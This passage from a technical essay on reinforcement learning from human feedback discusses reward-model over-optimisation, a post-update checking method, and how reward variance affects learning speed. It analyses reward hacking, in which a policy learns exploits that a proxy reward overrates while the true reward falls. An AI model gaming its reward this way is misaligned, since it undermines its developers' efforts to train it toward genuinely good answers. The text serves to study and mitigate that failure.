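The sum also preserves old mistakes for a while. Suppose the first reward model scores an exploit 3 points above a good answer, and every later one correctly scores it 1 point below. It then takes three more rounds for the ratio of exploits to good answers to return to its starting value. In practice recovery could be much slower, because a policy that hardly ever gives the good answer produces few examples to learn from. This may partly explain why the damaged policies of Wolf and colleagues did not recover.

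### Checking the last update

Most training algorithms do not test whether their last update helped. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check to existing algorithms. After each update, the new policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, and the method compares its average reward with the averages from the last few rounds:

feedback = (current average − past average) / standard deviation of past averages.

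If the feedback is positive, the method pushes the policy further in the direction of the last update, in proportion to the feedback. If it is negative, the method partly reverses the update, usually at a tenth of the strength. Suppose that recent batches averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An average of 0.53 gives a feedback of 1.5, so the method reinforces the update at a strength of 1.5. An average of 0.47 gives a feedback of −1.5, so the method reverses the update at a strength of 0.15.

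Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on tasks with checkable answers. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.9 to 46.1 per cent with group relative policy optimisation, and from 44.0 to 45.8 with PPO. Average scores also improved on programming and tool-use tasks. Reversing bad updates at full strength gave only 44.5 per cent in mathematics, and Wang and colleagues call this setting overly conservative. Results on one benchmark moved in steps of 3.7 points, and each step changed the average by about 0.7 points, so some differences between settings may be noise.

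Checking an update on a fresh batch can show that an apparent gain was luck, but not that the reward is wrong, because the same reward scores the check. This matters little when a verifier compares mathematical answers with known solutions, but with a learned reward model the check could make over-optimisation worse. In the repeated-step model with the same reward model throughout, the proxy reward rises by 0.5 at every step, so the feedback would be positive after every update. From the fifth step on, the method would reinforce updates that lower the true reward.

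The stated objective, to maximise the sum of the gains from all updates, does not supply a stopping point either. Each gain is the difference between successive rewards, so the sum is the final reward minus the initial one. Wang and colleagues prove that maximising this sum is the same as maximising the final reward. They use improvement to guide the search, whereas the improvement-margin rule uses it to decide whether to accept a policy.

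The check also comes after training has changed the policy. That is acceptable during an experiment, but designers who deploy every version would need to run the check first. The comparison also covers only a recent window (eight rounds worked well), so if the policy gets worse and stays worse, the lower level eventually becomes the standard.

An independent version would need human comparisons or a separate evaluator, and it might still miss the exact turning point. The fifth step in the model loses only 0.06, and detecting this takes 49 times as many judgements as detecting the first step's gain of 0.44. Missing that loss for one round does little harm, though, and the later losses are larger and easier to detect. A separate evaluator is also likely to become less reliable if designers use it in every round, because keeping only the updates that pass will gradually select for its mistakes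 too.

### Rewards that are too flat to learn from

The repeated-step model assumes that each round reaches its required proxy gain without much difficulty. How long this takes depends partly on the spread of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's responses to the same prompt. If the likely responses all get nearly the same score, the algorithm has little to tell it which ones to make more common. They prove that the time needed for a fixed gain in true reward is at least proportional to

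1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this lower bound. The bound applies even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, because correctly ranked responses can still have nearly equal scores.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters and a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then compared five learned proxies with a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but squeezed the scores together. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did, because a large variance in scores speeds up learning whether the differences are right or wrong. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the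 true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

Fresh comparisons can help here as well. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's own responses had a reward variance of 0.63, compared with 0.31 for the one trained entirely on responses from other models. It ranked 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's responses correctly, against 59 per cent for the other proxy, but only 63 per cent of pairs from other models, against 76 per cent. A standard benchmark might therefore give a higher score to the proxy that is worse for the next update. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model which lets one policy improve quickly can make another improve arbitrarily slowly, so a reward that worked well in the first round may vary too little across the policy's responses by the fifth.

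Some cautious methods flatten the reward on purpose. The reward ceiling of Fu and colleagues, for example, slows learning where they found the reward model less reliable. This slowdown is part of the protection, but it is wasteful if the reward is flat where the policy could still genuinely improve.

Huang, Xia and colleagues found that late in training, as the responses to a prompt became more alike, their reward model often gave them all nearly identical scores. They added a term that pushes the scores apart. This strengthens the signal to the algorithm but doesn't solve the problem, because without new evidence it can enlarge errors as easily as real differences in quality.

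When a candidate fails to reach the required proxy gain, there may be no improvement within the policy's reach, or the reward may be too flat for training to find one. To investigate, designers can ask people to compare several of the current policy's responses to the same prompt, and repeat this for many prompts. If people consistently prefer some responses but the reward model scores them all about the same, the policy can still improve, and designers need a better reward model before they continue.
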